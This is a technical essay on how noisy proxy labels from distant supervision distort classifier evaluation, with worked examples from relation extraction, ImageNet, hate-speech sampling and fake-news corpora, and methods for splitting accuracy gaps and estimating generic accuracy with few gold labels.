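| Training examples | May treat: F1 on proxy labels | May treat: F1 on gold labels | May prevent: F1 on proxy labels | May prevent: F1 on gold labels |
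|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.1 | 49.8 | 26.5 | 27.9 |
| 4,000 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 19.1 | 22.2 |
| 6,000 | 58.8 | 52.8 | 23.7 | 18.2 |
| 8,000 | 57.9 | 51.5 | 32.3 | 30.0 |
| 10,000 | 58.8 | 48.0 | 41.6 | 44.2 |
| 12,000 | 59.0 | 45.3 | 43.1 | 33.7 |
| 14,000 | 57.9 | 45.2 | 53.0 | 41.6 |
| 16,000 | 59.9 | 46.9 | 52.3 | 33.7 |

Scoring against the proxy labels overstated the system's performance in 12 of the 16 tests, by up to 13.76 points for "may treat" and 18.58 for "may prevent". With the least training data, it slightly understated performance on both relations. Roller and Stevenson's explanation is that the system was trained on proxy labels and came to model them more closely than the gold ones. That fits the arithmetic, since a system that learns more of the patterns in the proxy labels will share more of their errors.

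The noise would also have misled anyone who relied on the proxy score to decide how much training data to use. For "may treat", the proxy score is highest at 16,000 examples, but F1 on gold labels is lower there (46.9) than at 6,000 examples (52.8).

The results for "may prevent" rest on very few pairs. The published recall figures are all multiples of 1/41 for the proxy labels and 1/59 for the gold labels, so there must have been 41 proxy positives and 59 gold positives. At 16,000 examples the system flagged 24 pairs, of which 17 were positive according to the proxy and 14 according to the annotators. F1 was 18.58 points lower against the gold labels, mostly because the annotators had found more positive pairs for the system to miss. Even if they had also counted 17 of the flagged pairs as positive, F1 would have dropped from 52 to 41. The "may treat" results are steadier because they rest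 on 140 gold positives, and they deserve more weight.

### News text: the same collection, opposite results

Two groups have relabelled NYT10, a widely used collection of New York Times sentences labelled by matching them against Freebase. One group found that scores were mostly lower with human labels, and the other found that they were higher.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Accurate and Consistent Evaluation*, compared proxy and human labels on the same cases. Their annotators read 9,955 sentences that the proxy had labelled with a relation and found that only 5,202 (52%) expressed it. Four systems trained on individual sentences lost between 14 and 16 points of F1 when scored against the human labels instead of the proxy labels. The whole loss came from precision, which fell from about 72% to between 42% and 45%, while recall held steady or rose a little.

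Four other systems trained on "bags", groups of sentences that mention the same two names. This lets a system give more weight to the sentences in a bag that seem to express the relation. On individual sentences, these systems' F1 scores on proxy labels and human labels differed by about one point at most, and two of the four scored slightly higher on human labels. A small difference between the two scores doesn't show that a classifier is good, though. These systems' F1 on human labels was only 30% to 35%, compared with 39% to 46% for the systems trained on individual sentences.

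Zhu and colleagues could catch only one kind of proxy error because every sentence in their test set had a relation according to Freebase. The annotators never saw sentences that stated a fact missing from the database. A system that finds such a fact is marked wrong under proxy labels, and their comparison doesn't measure this penalty.

*Manual Evaluation Matters* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2021) included some of those sentences. Four annotators read each of 9,744 sentences without seeing the proxy labels and chose from 25 relations, including "no relation". The proxy labels were right for 47.1% of the pairs of names. Of the facts in the proxy labels, 69.1% were correct, but the labels included only 33.9% of the facts that the annotators found. A system that extracted exactly the right facts from these sentences would have an F1 of about 0.45 against the proxy labels.

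Yet every system that Gao and colleagues tested scored higher on the human-labelled set, as in these examples:

| System | F1 on the proxy-labelled test set | F1 on the human-labelled test set |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, a simple neural network | 30.3 | 50.4 |
| BGWA | 37.4 | 54.0 |
| PCNN with attention, trained on bags | 39.1 | 56.5 |
| RL-DSRE | 39.5 | 55.9 |
| RESIDE | 40.5 | 43.3 |
| BERT, a pretrained language model | 51.2 | 62.4 |

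The rise of 10 or 20 points can't all be attributed to label noise, because the test sentences changed as well as the labels. In the proxy-labelled test set, 96% of the sentences had no relation. Reading all of them was too much work, so the researchers took the sentences with a proxy relation and added the 5,000 others that a BERT model rated most likely to state one. In the resulting set, only 32% of the sentences had no relation. With fewer sentences without a relation, a classifier has fewer chances to raise a false alarm, so its precision rises even if every label is correct. Facts missing from Freebase may also explain some of the rise, but the table doesn't show how much comes from each cause.

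The changes in the systems' ranking are firmer evidence. An easier mix of cases should help most systems, so it does not readily explain why RESIDE went from the best score among the systems without BERT to the worst score of all. Gao and colleagues suspect that RESIDE and BGWA, which both showed unusually large changes, had overfitted to the types of the names, such as person or place. PCNN and RL-DSRE also switched places, but this is weaker evidence because they scored within a point of each other on both tests.

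The researchers also compared two systems on the same cases with both sets of labels, which rules out the mix of cases as an explanation. Among the most confident predictions, BERT was clearly ahead of PCNN on proxy labels but clearly behind it on human labels. The researchers read BERT's mistakes and found that most were facts that Freebase contains but the sentence does not state. For instance, the writer Arthur Schnitzler was born in Vienna, and BERT gave that relation to a sentence that said only that he wrote a story set there. The proxy label is wrong in the same way, so this is a shared error. Hiding the names from BERT made its most confident predictions more precise, which suggests that it had been relying on the names.

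Later work has not always changed one thing at a time. Vasquez (2026), in *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification*, studied subject labels in the US Department of Energy's catalogue of research documents. F1 for broad subjects was 0.64 against the catalogue's own labels and 0.37 against verified ones. But the 0.64 comes from a pretrained language model and the 0.37 from a simpler model based on word counts, and Vasquez was the only person who verified the 1,000 test records. The larger fall, from 0.54 to 0.03 for narrow subjects, is even weaker evidence, because only the first figure comes from a test that limited the models to their 100 highest-ranked labels.

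### When noise changes which model wins

Developers often care less about a model's exact score than about whether it beats another model. For two classifiers A and B, tested on the same cases in a two-class task:

score of A − score of B = (e_B − e_A) + 2(c_A − c_B)

The proxy's error rate n has dropped out because it affects both classifiers equally. The comparison is skewed only when one classifier shares more errors with the proxy than the other does. If A is truly 3 points more accurate but B shares 2 points more of the proxy's errors, B will score 1 point higher.

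Independent label errors leave the better classifier ahead but multiply its lead by 1 − 2n, where n is the proportion of wrong labels. With 5% noise, a 3-point lead becomes 2.7 points. With 40% noise, it becomes 0.6 points, and researchers would need at least 25 times as many test cases to detect it with the same confidence. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, calculated how many noisy test cases it takes to match one perfectly labelled case, and found that the number can be surprisingly low at realistic error rates. The noise that Roller and Stevenson measured is far too high for this result to be reassuring.

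Benchmarks labelled by people also contain errors, though usually far fewer than proxy labels do. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* that, on average, at least 3.3% of the test labels in ten popular datasets were wrong. Correcting the errors in ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, left the overall ranking of 34 image classifiers practically unchanged. On only the images whose labels were corrected, however, the large model NASNet fell from 1st to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from 34th to 1st.

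Some of that reversal is inevitable, because any model that matches a wrong label becomes wrong when the label is corrected. But the larger models also matched the wrong labels more often. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models are better at learning the annotators' systematic mistakes, or that designers chose among versions of them by scores on the flawed labels, but they did not test which is right. They estimated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if about 9% of the test images were originally mislabelled, up from 2.9% in the set they used. Distantly supervised test sets often have several times that much noise.

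More recent checks have found more errors in ImageNet. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used other researchers' relabelling of all its validation images, in which 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Guo also examined ImageNet-Hard, a test set whose builders kept images that a model had failed to classify. A correct answer counts as a failure when the label is wrong, so this method collects label errors along with difficult images. Of the photographs that ImageNet-Hard took from ImageNet, 32% had no correct label.

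A score that barely changes after relabelling is weak evidence that the original labels were sound, because corrections can raise and lower it by similar amounts. When Guo accepted only the classes that annotators had found in each image, 26% of the best model's apparent errors were counted as correct and 13% of its apparent successes were counted as wrong. The model had started with more successes than errors, so the two effects almost cancelled, and its accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. The ranking of the 103 models also changed little, and those in the top ten moved by at most two places.

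*SALUS* (2026) estimates that 37% of the answers are wrong in the development set of BIRD, a leading benchmark for systems that turn written questions into database queries. With that many errors, the set cannot reliably separate the top system from the next 20. BIRD's official ranking uses a separate hidden test set, and it agrees fairly well with the development-set ranking, with a Kendall's tau of 0.66 (1 would mean identical order). But nobody outside the benchmark can check the hidden labels, and if they contain the same kinds of mistakes, systems that have learned those mistakes would do well on both sets.

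Errors can also spread from one benchmark to another. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces some wrong labels to earlier datasets, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Mistakes in these datasets reappear in later benchmarks, sometimes in many generated variants of one question. Testing a model on a second benchmark gives little protection against such errors if both benchmarks took their labels from the same source. The most common source of errors in the audit was the benchmarks' construction rules, under which an answer counted as correct because it satisfied the rule, even when another answer was better.

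## Testing on generic data and splitting the gap

Scoring the same cases against both sets of labels covers only the cases that the proxy selected, so researchers need gold labels on a sample of generic data to assess the rest. If they also train a second classifier on such data, they can estimate how much of the accuracy gap comes from the labels, how much from harder cases and how much from training on unrepresentative cases.

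### Drawing the sample

A test result describes the population the test cases came from, so researchers should define that population before they collect any data. *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization* (Elangovan, He and colleagues, 2024) takes this rule from medicine, where researchers specify a trial's study population so that the results apply to a known group of patients. The paper notes that widely used language benchmarks have no clearly defined population, which makes it easy to dismiss a bad result on new text as "out of distribution". For a classifier of political leaning, "Twitter users" is too vague. A better definition would specify the country, the period, the minimum number of tweets and whether to include people who never discuss politics.

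The next step is to draw cases from that population at random, without using the proxy. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) did this for hate speech. The researchers started with all of the roughly 375 million tweets posted in 24 hours in September 2022, dropped retweets, and drew 20,000 at random for each of eight languages and four countries. Three annotators read each of the 240,000 tweets. The language samples represent that day's original tweets in each language. The country samples leave out users whose profiles give no recognisable location, because the researchers used profile locations to infer each user's country.

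Most projects can afford far fewer labels. For a random sample of N cases and an accuracy of a, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/N)

With 400 cases and an accuracy of 70%, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points either way. That is small enough to distinguish a classifier that scores 92% on its proxy test and 70% in general use from one with no gap. Halving the margin takes 1,600 cases. The formula assumes independent cases, so 400 tweets from 40 people would give a less certain result than 400 tweets from 400 people.

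### Labelling the sample

Annotators should not see the proxy labels or the classifier's output. If they copy some of the classifier's mistakes, the test will count those mistakes as correct answers, and the gap will look smaller than it is.

Studies find fairly consistently that suggested labels influence annotators, though the size of the effect varies. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowd workers who saw a language model's suggested labels on a deliberately ambiguous task showed anchoring bias, a pull towards the first answer shown. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checking an AI system's labels on tables of emissions data had a weak tendency to leave errors uncorrected. Annotators who liked AI less made more corrections and were more accurate overall.

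Language models used as annotators have the same problem. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports a test of GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, on 219 business messages that people had labelled. The model classified 76% of them correctly when the prompt contained no label and 68% when it contained a wrong one. On 222 other messages, all mislabelled by an earlier classifier, GPT-4.1 corrected 22% without the earlier label in the prompt and 11% with it. The second test is closer to using a model to check proxy labels.

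*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) reports that a model's hints had a negligible effect on annotators of hateful images and text. When they labelled 500 new cases without hints, their agreement with one another was 0.57 on the kappa scale, compared with 0.59 with hints. But hints could make their labels less accurate without changing their agreement much.

Annotators who aren't shown the script's label may still see the proxy, such as a sad face in the message, and rely on it as heavily as the script did. Researchers comparing proxy-selected and generic cases should also mix the two in one batch. If different annotators label them, or the same annotators label them months apart, a difference in labeling standards will look like a difference between the populations.

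Some generic cases have no clear answer, so annotators need a "cannot tell" option. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) offered annotators "yes", "no" and "unsure", citing survey research that such an option does not encourage careless answering and helps identify ambiguous cases. The option should be separate from "no". *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) includes a case study on toxic comments in which the choices were "very toxic", "toxic" and "no/unsure", so a rater in doubt gave the same answer as one who was sure the comment was harmless.

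Tonneau and colleagues' annotators had to label each tweet hateful, offensive or neutral. Among the tweets labelled neutral that classifiers had rated most hateful, the researchers found many replies that might have been hateful but lacked the context needed to tell. A classifier that flagged one of these was marked wrong, even though it may have been right.

A report should state how often annotators could not tell, because dropping those cases changes the population. Suppose annotators cannot decide on 40 of 400 cases and the classifier is right on 252 of the other 360. Its accuracy is 70% on the cases people could judge. Over all 400, it is between 63% and 73%, depending on how many of the undecided cases the classifier got right. If annotators cannot decide on half the cases, the range is 50 points wide, and a single accuracy figure is not very informative.

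### When the class is rare

Generic data usually contain far fewer positive cases than proxy-selected data, which lowers precision. If π is the class share, r the recall and f the false-positive rate (the fraction of negative cases that the classifier wrongly flags), then:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

For the classifier in the earlier example, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%:

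| Class share | Precision | Positive cases in a random sample of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 200 |
| 10% | 67% | 40 |
| 2% | 27% | 8 |
| 0.7% | 11% | about 3 |

When only 2% of cases are positive, almost three out of four flags are false alarms. A random sample of 400 would also be nearly useless for measuring recall, since it would contain only about eight positive cases.

This arithmetic can explain results that seem to show that a model was badly trained. Elangovan and colleagues describe a model that identifies pairs of proteins in medical abstracts where one protein modifies the other by phosphorylation. Its precision was 62.5% on the official test set, but when experts checked 30 of its high-confidence predictions on other abstracts, only six (20%) were right. Elangovan and colleagues suspect that the model relied on surface patterns, such as how close together the proteins' names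 were. They have some evidence for this, because a small decision tree built on such patterns matched the model's predictions better than it matched the true labels.

But 12.5% of the pairs in the test set were positive, and the share in random abstracts is probably much lower. The published counts imply that the model found 15 of the 44 positive pairs in the test set and wrongly flagged 9 of the 308 negative ones. If its error rates stayed the same and only 2% of pairs were positive, its precision would be 19%. High-confidence predictions should be more precise than that, so the shortcut may still explain part of the fall in precision, but the fall does not prove it.

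Tonneau and colleagues tested public hate-speech classifiers by average precision, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. The average was 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Some of this fall would occur with any classifier, because a random ranking has an average precision equal to the share of hateful tweets, which was only 0.7% in the random sample. Other factors also affect the score. The best classifier for Nigeria reached 31% and the best for Kenya 9%, although the shares of hateful tweets were almost the same (0.3% and 0.2%). On average, 32% of the 50 highest-scored tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful.

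Reading 20,000 tweets per language turned up only about 140 hateful ones on average. A method that needs less annotation is to run the classifier on a large unlabelled sample and choose cases to annotate by score, taking a larger share from the most informative score ranges. Each chosen case is weighted by 1 divided by its probability of being chosen (its Horvitz–Thompson weight), so a case with a 1 in 30 chance stands for 30 cases.

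In 100,000 generic cases with a class share of 2%, the classifier from the table would flag 6,700, of which 1,800 would be positive. A random sample of 400 would include only about 27 flagged cases, so the margin of error on precision would be about 17 points. If researchers instead draw 200 of the flagged cases and 200 of the rest, the margin falls to about 6 points. Each flagged case in the sample then has a weight of 33.5, and each unflagged case 466.5.

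Recall remains difficult to estimate because it depends on the 200 positive cases that the classifier missed, scattered among 93,300 unflagged ones. A sample of 200 unflagged cases would contain none of them about two times in three, and the estimate of recall would then be 100%. If the sample contained one, the estimate would be about 79%. Researchers can do better by dividing the unflagged cases into bands by score and sampling more heavily just below the threshold, but this helps only if most of the missed cases are there. A distantly supervised classifier may give very low scores to positive cases that look nothing like those the proxy selected, so researchers still need to sample a reasonable number of cases from the lowest band, and every case must have some chance of being chosen.

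*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested this kind of sampling in a simulation, drawing 60 cases from each of ten score groups. It reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 under random sampling to 0.014, and the spread of the precision estimates from 0.045 to 0.036. The study computed F1 separately for each group and then took a weighted average, which generally differs from F1 on the whole population. It is safer to weight the counts of correct flags, false alarms and misses, sum each one across the groups, and compute F1 from the totals.

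*AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with about a million simulated bank transactions, of which 0.12% were illicit. It kept all 1,251 illicit transactions and sampled 2,502 legal ones, favouring those that existing classifiers rated as suspicious. Flagging every transaction gives a precision of 33.3% on this subset, which weighting corrects to 0.123%. Seven language models had precision of 32% to 34% on the subset, no better than flagging everything. These results are weak evidence of the models' ability, because the prompts did not clearly identify which transaction to judge.

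When Nitarach and colleagues tested the method on a type of classifier they had not used to choose the sample, the typical error in F1 was at most 2.6 points, compared with 4.4 to 7.4 points for uniform sampling of the legal transactions. The 95% confidence intervals were still 27 to 55 points wide. The researchers also already knew which transactions were illicit and could keep every one, an advantage that generic data do not offer.

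### Splitting the gap

Suppose a classifier scores 92% on its proxy test set. Annotators give gold labels to a random sample of that set and find that the proxy is wrong on 8% of the sample and that the classifier makes the same mistake on 6% of the sample. By the formula for shared errors (2c − n), the proxy score is 4 points too high, so the classifier's true accuracy on proxy-selected cases is 88%. On a generic sample with gold labels, its accuracy is 71%.

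The total gap is 21 points, of which 4 come from the labels and 17 from the change of cases. The 17 points could arise in two ways. Generic cases may be harder for any classifier, or this classifier may have learned the wrong things from proxy-selected data. To separate these explanations, researchers can train a second classifier on generic cases with gold labels and test it on other generic cases. Say that it reaches 78%:

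| Classifier's training data | Test cases | Test labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy-selected, proxy labels | Proxy-selected | Proxy | 92% |
| Proxy-selected, proxy labels | Proxy-selected | Gold | 88% |
| Generic, gold labels | Generic | Gold | 78% |
| Proxy-selected, proxy labels | Generic | Gold | 71% |

The drops between successive rows split the gap into 4 points from the labels, 10 from difficulty and 7 from training. The 4 points were an artifact of the labels. Training on generic gold labels could recover the 7 points. The other 10 would remain, and recovering them, if that is possible at all, would take more data, better features or a better model.

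*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for classifiers that move to new settings, explains why the second classifier is necessary. One of its tasks is to find heads of wheat in photographs, with training images from Europe and test images from North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to pick out, so accuracy could drop between continents even for a model trained entirely on North American fields. The researchers therefore trained another model on images from both continents. It scored 63.3% on the test fields, while the model trained without North American images scored 49.6%. The 13.7-point difference is due to the training data, and the full effect may be larger, because a model trained only on the test region might have done better.

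Another dataset gave the opposite result. The task was to predict whether pedestrians whom New York police stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. Accuracy differed widely between racial groups and between locations, and training models specifically on the groups or places with the worst results did not reduce the differences. The researchers concluded that the data were noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing. More representative training data would not have solved that problem.

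### What the parts depend on

The same gap can be split in other reasonable ways, which give different parts. For example, the parts can depend on whether we change the labels or the cases first. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) sets out the usual split in research on changing data, which changes the inputs first and then the relation between inputs and outcomes. That order is often impossible in distant supervision, because an emoticon or a database match cannot label most generic cases.

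A proxy that labels everything, such as a language model, allows both orders, and neither is more correct. Suppose the classifier in the example scores 82% on generic cases against such a proxy's labels. Changing the cases first then lowers the score by 10 points, and changing the labels next lowers it by another 11. In the other order, the labels account for 4 points and the cases for 17. The splits differ because the proxy makes more errors on generic cases than on the original ones, and the classifier shares many of those errors.

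A common solution is to average over all possible orders, which gives what economists call Shapley values. In the example, this would assign 7.5 points to the labels and 13.5 to the cases. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, applied this method to software that outlines multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. When the test used a different annotator's outlines, the change in annotation accounted for 7.4 points of the average drop and the change in images for 1.6. When the scans came from a different hospital, the images accounted for 6.5 points and the annotation for 2.6. These averages are in the expected direction, but they are a poor guide to any single case because the results varied by about 6 to 9 points between tests. Averaging also still involves a choice, which is to treat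 every order as equally relevant.

The difficulty part of the gap depends on the classifier used to measure it. In the example, the 10 points compare two classifiers, each tested on the kind of data it was trained on. If the generic-trained classifier scored 84% on proxy-selected cases, its accuracy would drop by only 6 points on generic cases, compared with 17 points for the proxy-trained classifier.

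The split also depends on the size of the generic training set. Gold labels are expensive, so the second classifier may have learned from 1,000 cases while the first learned from a million. If more gold labels raised the second classifier's accuracy from 78% to 82%, the difficulty part would shrink to 6 points and the training part would grow to 11. With too few gold labels, it could score below 71%, and training on proxy labels would appear to help. Each result would be correct for the number of training cases used, so a report should give that number alongside the split. Researchers can also retrain the first classifier on a random subset of the proxy-labelled data, equal in size to the generic training set, to separate the effect of data quality from that of quantity.

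Sampling error adds further uncertainty. With 400 gold-labelled cases of each kind, the label part in the example would be 4 points with a margin of about 3, and the difficulty part 10 points with a margin of about 5. Assuming that exactly one of the two classifiers is right on 15% of the generic cases, the training part would be 7 points with a margin of about 4. A few hundred labels are enough to show which part is large, but not its exact size.

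Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a method that does not require a second classifier for the task. They train a program to tell the original cases from the new ones, and treat the cases it cannot place as common to both. They then divide the drop in performance into three parts:

- a larger share of hard cases of a familiar kind
- a changed relation between inputs and labels among the common cases
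- poor performance on cases that were rare or absent in training

Cai and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts employment. It was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% accurate in Maryland. If the drop came mostly from unfamiliar cases, the obvious remedy would be to survey the missing groups in Maryland. They concede that the division between familiar and unfamiliar cases is somewhat arbitrary. The method also requires the training data and the generic data to overlap. If every training message contains an emoticon and few generic messages do, the program can separate the two sets almost perfectly, which leaves very few similar messages on which to compare the labels.

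### A fake-news corpus labelled by publisher

Developers often test fake-news classifiers on ISOT, a public corpus, and often report accuracy above 98%. The corpus uses an article's source as a proxy for whether it is real or fake. The 21,417 "real" articles are all from the news agency Reuters, and the 23,481 "fake" ones are from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) investigated what a classifier learns from this corpus.

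The corpus has a subject field for each article, and the two classes have no subjects in common. A classifier given only this field had an F1 of 1.000. The tag "(Reuters)" appeared in 99% of the real articles and almost none of the fake ones, and 19% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set. Yet removing the subject field, the agency's name and the duplicates reduced F1 only from 0.994 to 0.981. Also deleting the 1,000 most informative words still left F1 at 0.926. The classifier had learned house style that runs through the whole text, such as Reuters's use of "said" and weekday names.

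Verma then trained classifiers on some subjects and tested them on others. F1 for the best simple classifier fell from 0.9905 to 0.8067, but the share of fake articles also fell, from 46% to 12%. When Verma removed some real articles from the test to restore the original share, F1 was 0.9427. Without restoring the share, choosing the best possible threshold for the new subjects raised F1 from 0.8067 to 0.8887. Verma therefore attributes most of the fall to class share and a badly placed threshold, and a smaller part to the classifier being worse at separating fake articles from real ones.

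This conclusion depends heavily on the order of the steps. On the new subjects, the classifier wrongly flagged about 5.5% of real articles, up from 0.6%. With the new error rates, changing the class share lowers F1 by 14 points (0.94 to 0.81), as in Verma's analysis. With the original error rates, the same change would lower F1 by less than 2 points (0.99 to 0.97), and the rise in errors would account for the other 17. The two changes together lower F1 much more than either does alone, because false alarms matter most when real articles greatly outnumber fake ones.

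A larger model did worse on the new subjects. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, had an F1 of 0.9993 on the usual test but 0.26 on the new subjects, where it flagged about three-quarters of the real articles as fake. A better threshold would have raised its F1 to 0.80, still below the simple classifier's best. The usual development process would not have revealed the problem, because the validation data came from the training subjects, and DistilBERT scored 0.9995 on it. Testing on later articles would not have revealed it either. When Verma split the corpus by date, both models' scores fell very little, presumably because the publishers' styles stayed the same.

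The tests on new subjects still used publisher labels, without checking whether each article was true, so they measure only the effect of changing the cases. Verma also tested the classifiers on 1,267 political statements from the test portion of LIAR, a collection that professional fact-checkers rated for truth. The classifiers' AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, close to guessing, and none was as accurate as a program that called every statement true.

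This result shows that the classifiers cannot judge short political claims, but not why. The statements average 18 words, compared with 415 for the articles, and also differ from them in source, purpose and labelling method. A fairer test would use individually fact-checked articles from many publishers. It would be especially useful if it included false stories from reliable publishers and true ones from unreliable publishers, since only those cases can distinguish a classifier that detects falsehood from one that recognises publishers.

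### When a proxy changes its meaning

The split above assumes that the proxy means the same thing wherever it applies, but a sad face might signal a complaint in messages to an airline and a joke in messages between friends. If so, a proxy error rate measured on one kind of message will be wrong for the other.

Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, call this supervision drift. It occurs between two settings, c and c′, when the same input has different chances of receiving a given proxy label:

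P(y | x, c) ≠ P(y | x, c′)

Here y is the proxy label, not the true one. A difference can therefore mean that the proxy has become less reliable, that the property itself relates differently to the input, or both. Telling which requires gold labels from each setting.

Shoeibi and colleagues studied this problem using data on CRISPR-Cas13d, a tool that reduces the activity of genes by cutting their RNA. They had no direct measure of how well it worked on each RNA molecule, so they used a proxy, the change in the amount of each molecule between day 2 and day 7 in one line of human cells. They trained models to predict this change from the amounts present in a single sample. A simple model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the proxy when the training and test data both came from day 2, and 0.40 when the training data came from a different cell line. The correlation fell to 0.01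 when the model was trained on day 2 data and tested on day 7 data.

The collapse over time is weaker evidence of drift than it looks. The researchers used the same proxy values in every test, so only the inputs changed. Because the proxy is the day 7 amount minus the day 2 amount, it is inherently related to the day 2 inputs, regardless of how well the tool worked. A model that learned this relation would fail on day 7 inputs even if the biology had stayed the same.

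Shoeibi and colleagues tried to rule out such leakage by recomputing the proxy from separate molecules. The correlation within day 2 then fell to 0.21, and the correlation for transfer between cell lines, which had seemed to work, became negative (−0.21). They describe the overall pattern as unchanged, but their results no longer showed transfer succeeding between cell lines and failing on a later day. They report no margins of error.

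The researchers propose comparing how strongly each input feature correlates with the proxy label in different settings, which requires no gold labels. A large change is a reason to stop relying on old test results, although they had only six pairs of settings to test whether it predicts failure. The comparison also cannot detect a proxy that is equally wrong everywhere. When a classifier moves to a new platform or period, a more direct check is to have annotators label a few hundred new cases that trigger the proxy and see whether the proxy's error rate has changed.

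## Estimating generic accuracy with few gold labels or none

Few projects can collect hundreds of new gold labels for every platform and period in which they use a classifier. How well the others can estimate its accuracy depends on whether they have an audit of the proxy's errors, a small gold sample of generic cases, or only the proxy labels.

### When the proxy's error rates are known

Researchers can calculate a classifier's true error rate from its error rate against the proxy labels if an earlier audit found what share of the proxy's negative labels (a) and positive labels (b) are wrong, and if the classifier's errors are unrelated to the proxy's.

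The calculation uses balanced error, the average of the miss rate m (the share of positive cases that the classifier marks negative) and the false-alarm rate f (the share of negative cases that it marks positive). Among the proxy positives, a fraction 1 − b really are positive, and the classifier misses m of those. The remaining fraction b are really negative, and each time the classifier correctly marks one negative, the test counts a miss. The same reasoning applies to the proxy negatives:

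measured miss rate = (1 − b)m + b(1 − f)

measured false-alarm rate = (1 − a)f + a(1 − m)

The average of these two rates is (1 − a − b) times the true balanced error, plus (a + b)/2. Therefore:

true error = (measured error − (a + b)/2) / (1 − a − b)

If 5% of the labels in each class are wrong, a measured error of 14% implies a true error of 10%. With so little noise, the correction is small and stable.

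The correction is much less stable at the noise levels that Roller and Stevenson found for "may treat", where a is 0.335 and b is 0.47. Measured errors of 45%, 43% and 40% then become 24%, 14% and an impossible −1%. The divisor is only 0.195, so any mistake in the measured error grows about fivefold. With 200 proxy positives and 200 proxy negatives, a measured error of 43% has a margin of about 5 points, which grows to about 25 points after correction. The noise rates are also uncertain. After an audit of 200 proxy positives, b could plausibly be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.54. A measured error of 43% would imply a true error of 24% if b were 0.40, and less than zero if b were 0.54.

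More audit data would narrow those margins, but it would not correct the estimate if the classifier has learned the proxy's mistakes. In the earlier example, the classifier is wrong on 150 of 1,000 cases and the proxy is wrong on 200. Suppose that both sets of errors fall evenly on two classes of equal size. If the two share 30 errors, as expected by chance, the measured error is 29% and the formula gives the correct answer, 15%. If they share 50, the measured error is 25% and the formula gives 8%. If they share 130, the measured error is 9% and the formula gives −18%. Researchers would know that a negative error rate is wrong, but 8% is plausible, and they could not tell from the proxy labels that the true error is almost twice as high.

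Independence is most plausible when the proxy and the classifier use different inputs, such as a Twitter profile and the user's tweets. Even then, both could mislabel the same account, for example if it parodies a party in both its profile and its tweets.

The formula also covers only the cases that the proxy labelled. To apply the result to generic cases, researchers would have to assume that, within each class, the classifier performs as well on the cases the proxy leaves out as on the ones it selects. The Twitter studies give good reason to doubt this.

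### A small gold sample and a cheap judge

Gold labels on a random generic sample make these assumptions unnecessary, but a few hundred of them leave a margin of several points. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to narrow it with a cheap judge, which here means any program that can guess whether the classifier is right about a case. A large language model could label each case, for example, and count the classifier as right whenever the two labels match. The judge will make mistakes, so researchers measure its average error on the gold cases and subtract it:

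estimated accuracy = judge's average on many generic cases − judge's average overstatement on the gold cases

Suppose the judge counts the classifier as right on 86% of 10,000 generic cases. On 300 other generic cases with gold labels, the judge overstates the classifier's accuracy by 9 points. Subtracting 9 from 86 gives an estimated accuracy of 77%. Survey statisticians have long used this calculation, which they call the "difference estimator".

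The standard error (about half the 95% margin) is:

standard error = √(v_d/n + v_j/N)

Here n is the number of gold cases, N is the number of judged cases, v_j is the variance of the judge's verdicts, and v_d is the variance of the judge's error. The error is 1 when the judge wrongly counts the classifier as right, −1 when it wrongly counts the classifier as wrong, and 0 otherwise. If the judge is wrong about 15% of cases, v_d is 0.15 − 0.09², or 0.142, and the standard error is 0.022. With the 300 gold labels alone, the standard error would be 0.024, so adding the judge's verdicts reduces it about as much as adding 65 gold labels would.

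A better judge helps far more, and a poor one does harm:

| Judge is wrong about | Judge overstates accuracy by | Standard error with 300 gold labels | Gold labels that would do as well alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of cases | 3 points | 0.013 | about 985 |
| 15% of cases | 9 points | 0.022 | about 365 |
| 25% of cases | 9 points | 0.029 | about 215 |

As a rule of thumb, the method helps only if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the classifier. A judge that is right 90% of the time is useful for testing a classifier that is right 77% of the time, but not one that is right 95% of the time.

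*PPI++* (2023) deals with poor judges by using the data to choose a weight for the judge's verdicts, between 0 (ignore the judge) and 1 (the original method). The result is essentially never worse than using the gold labels alone. For the judge that is wrong about 15% of cases, the best weight is about 0.63, which lowers the standard error slightly further, to 0.021.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for planning how many gold labels to collect. For the classifier in the example, a margin of error of 3 points would require about 760 gold labels without a judge, 640 with a judge that is wrong in about 15% of cases, or 225 with one that is wrong in about 5%.

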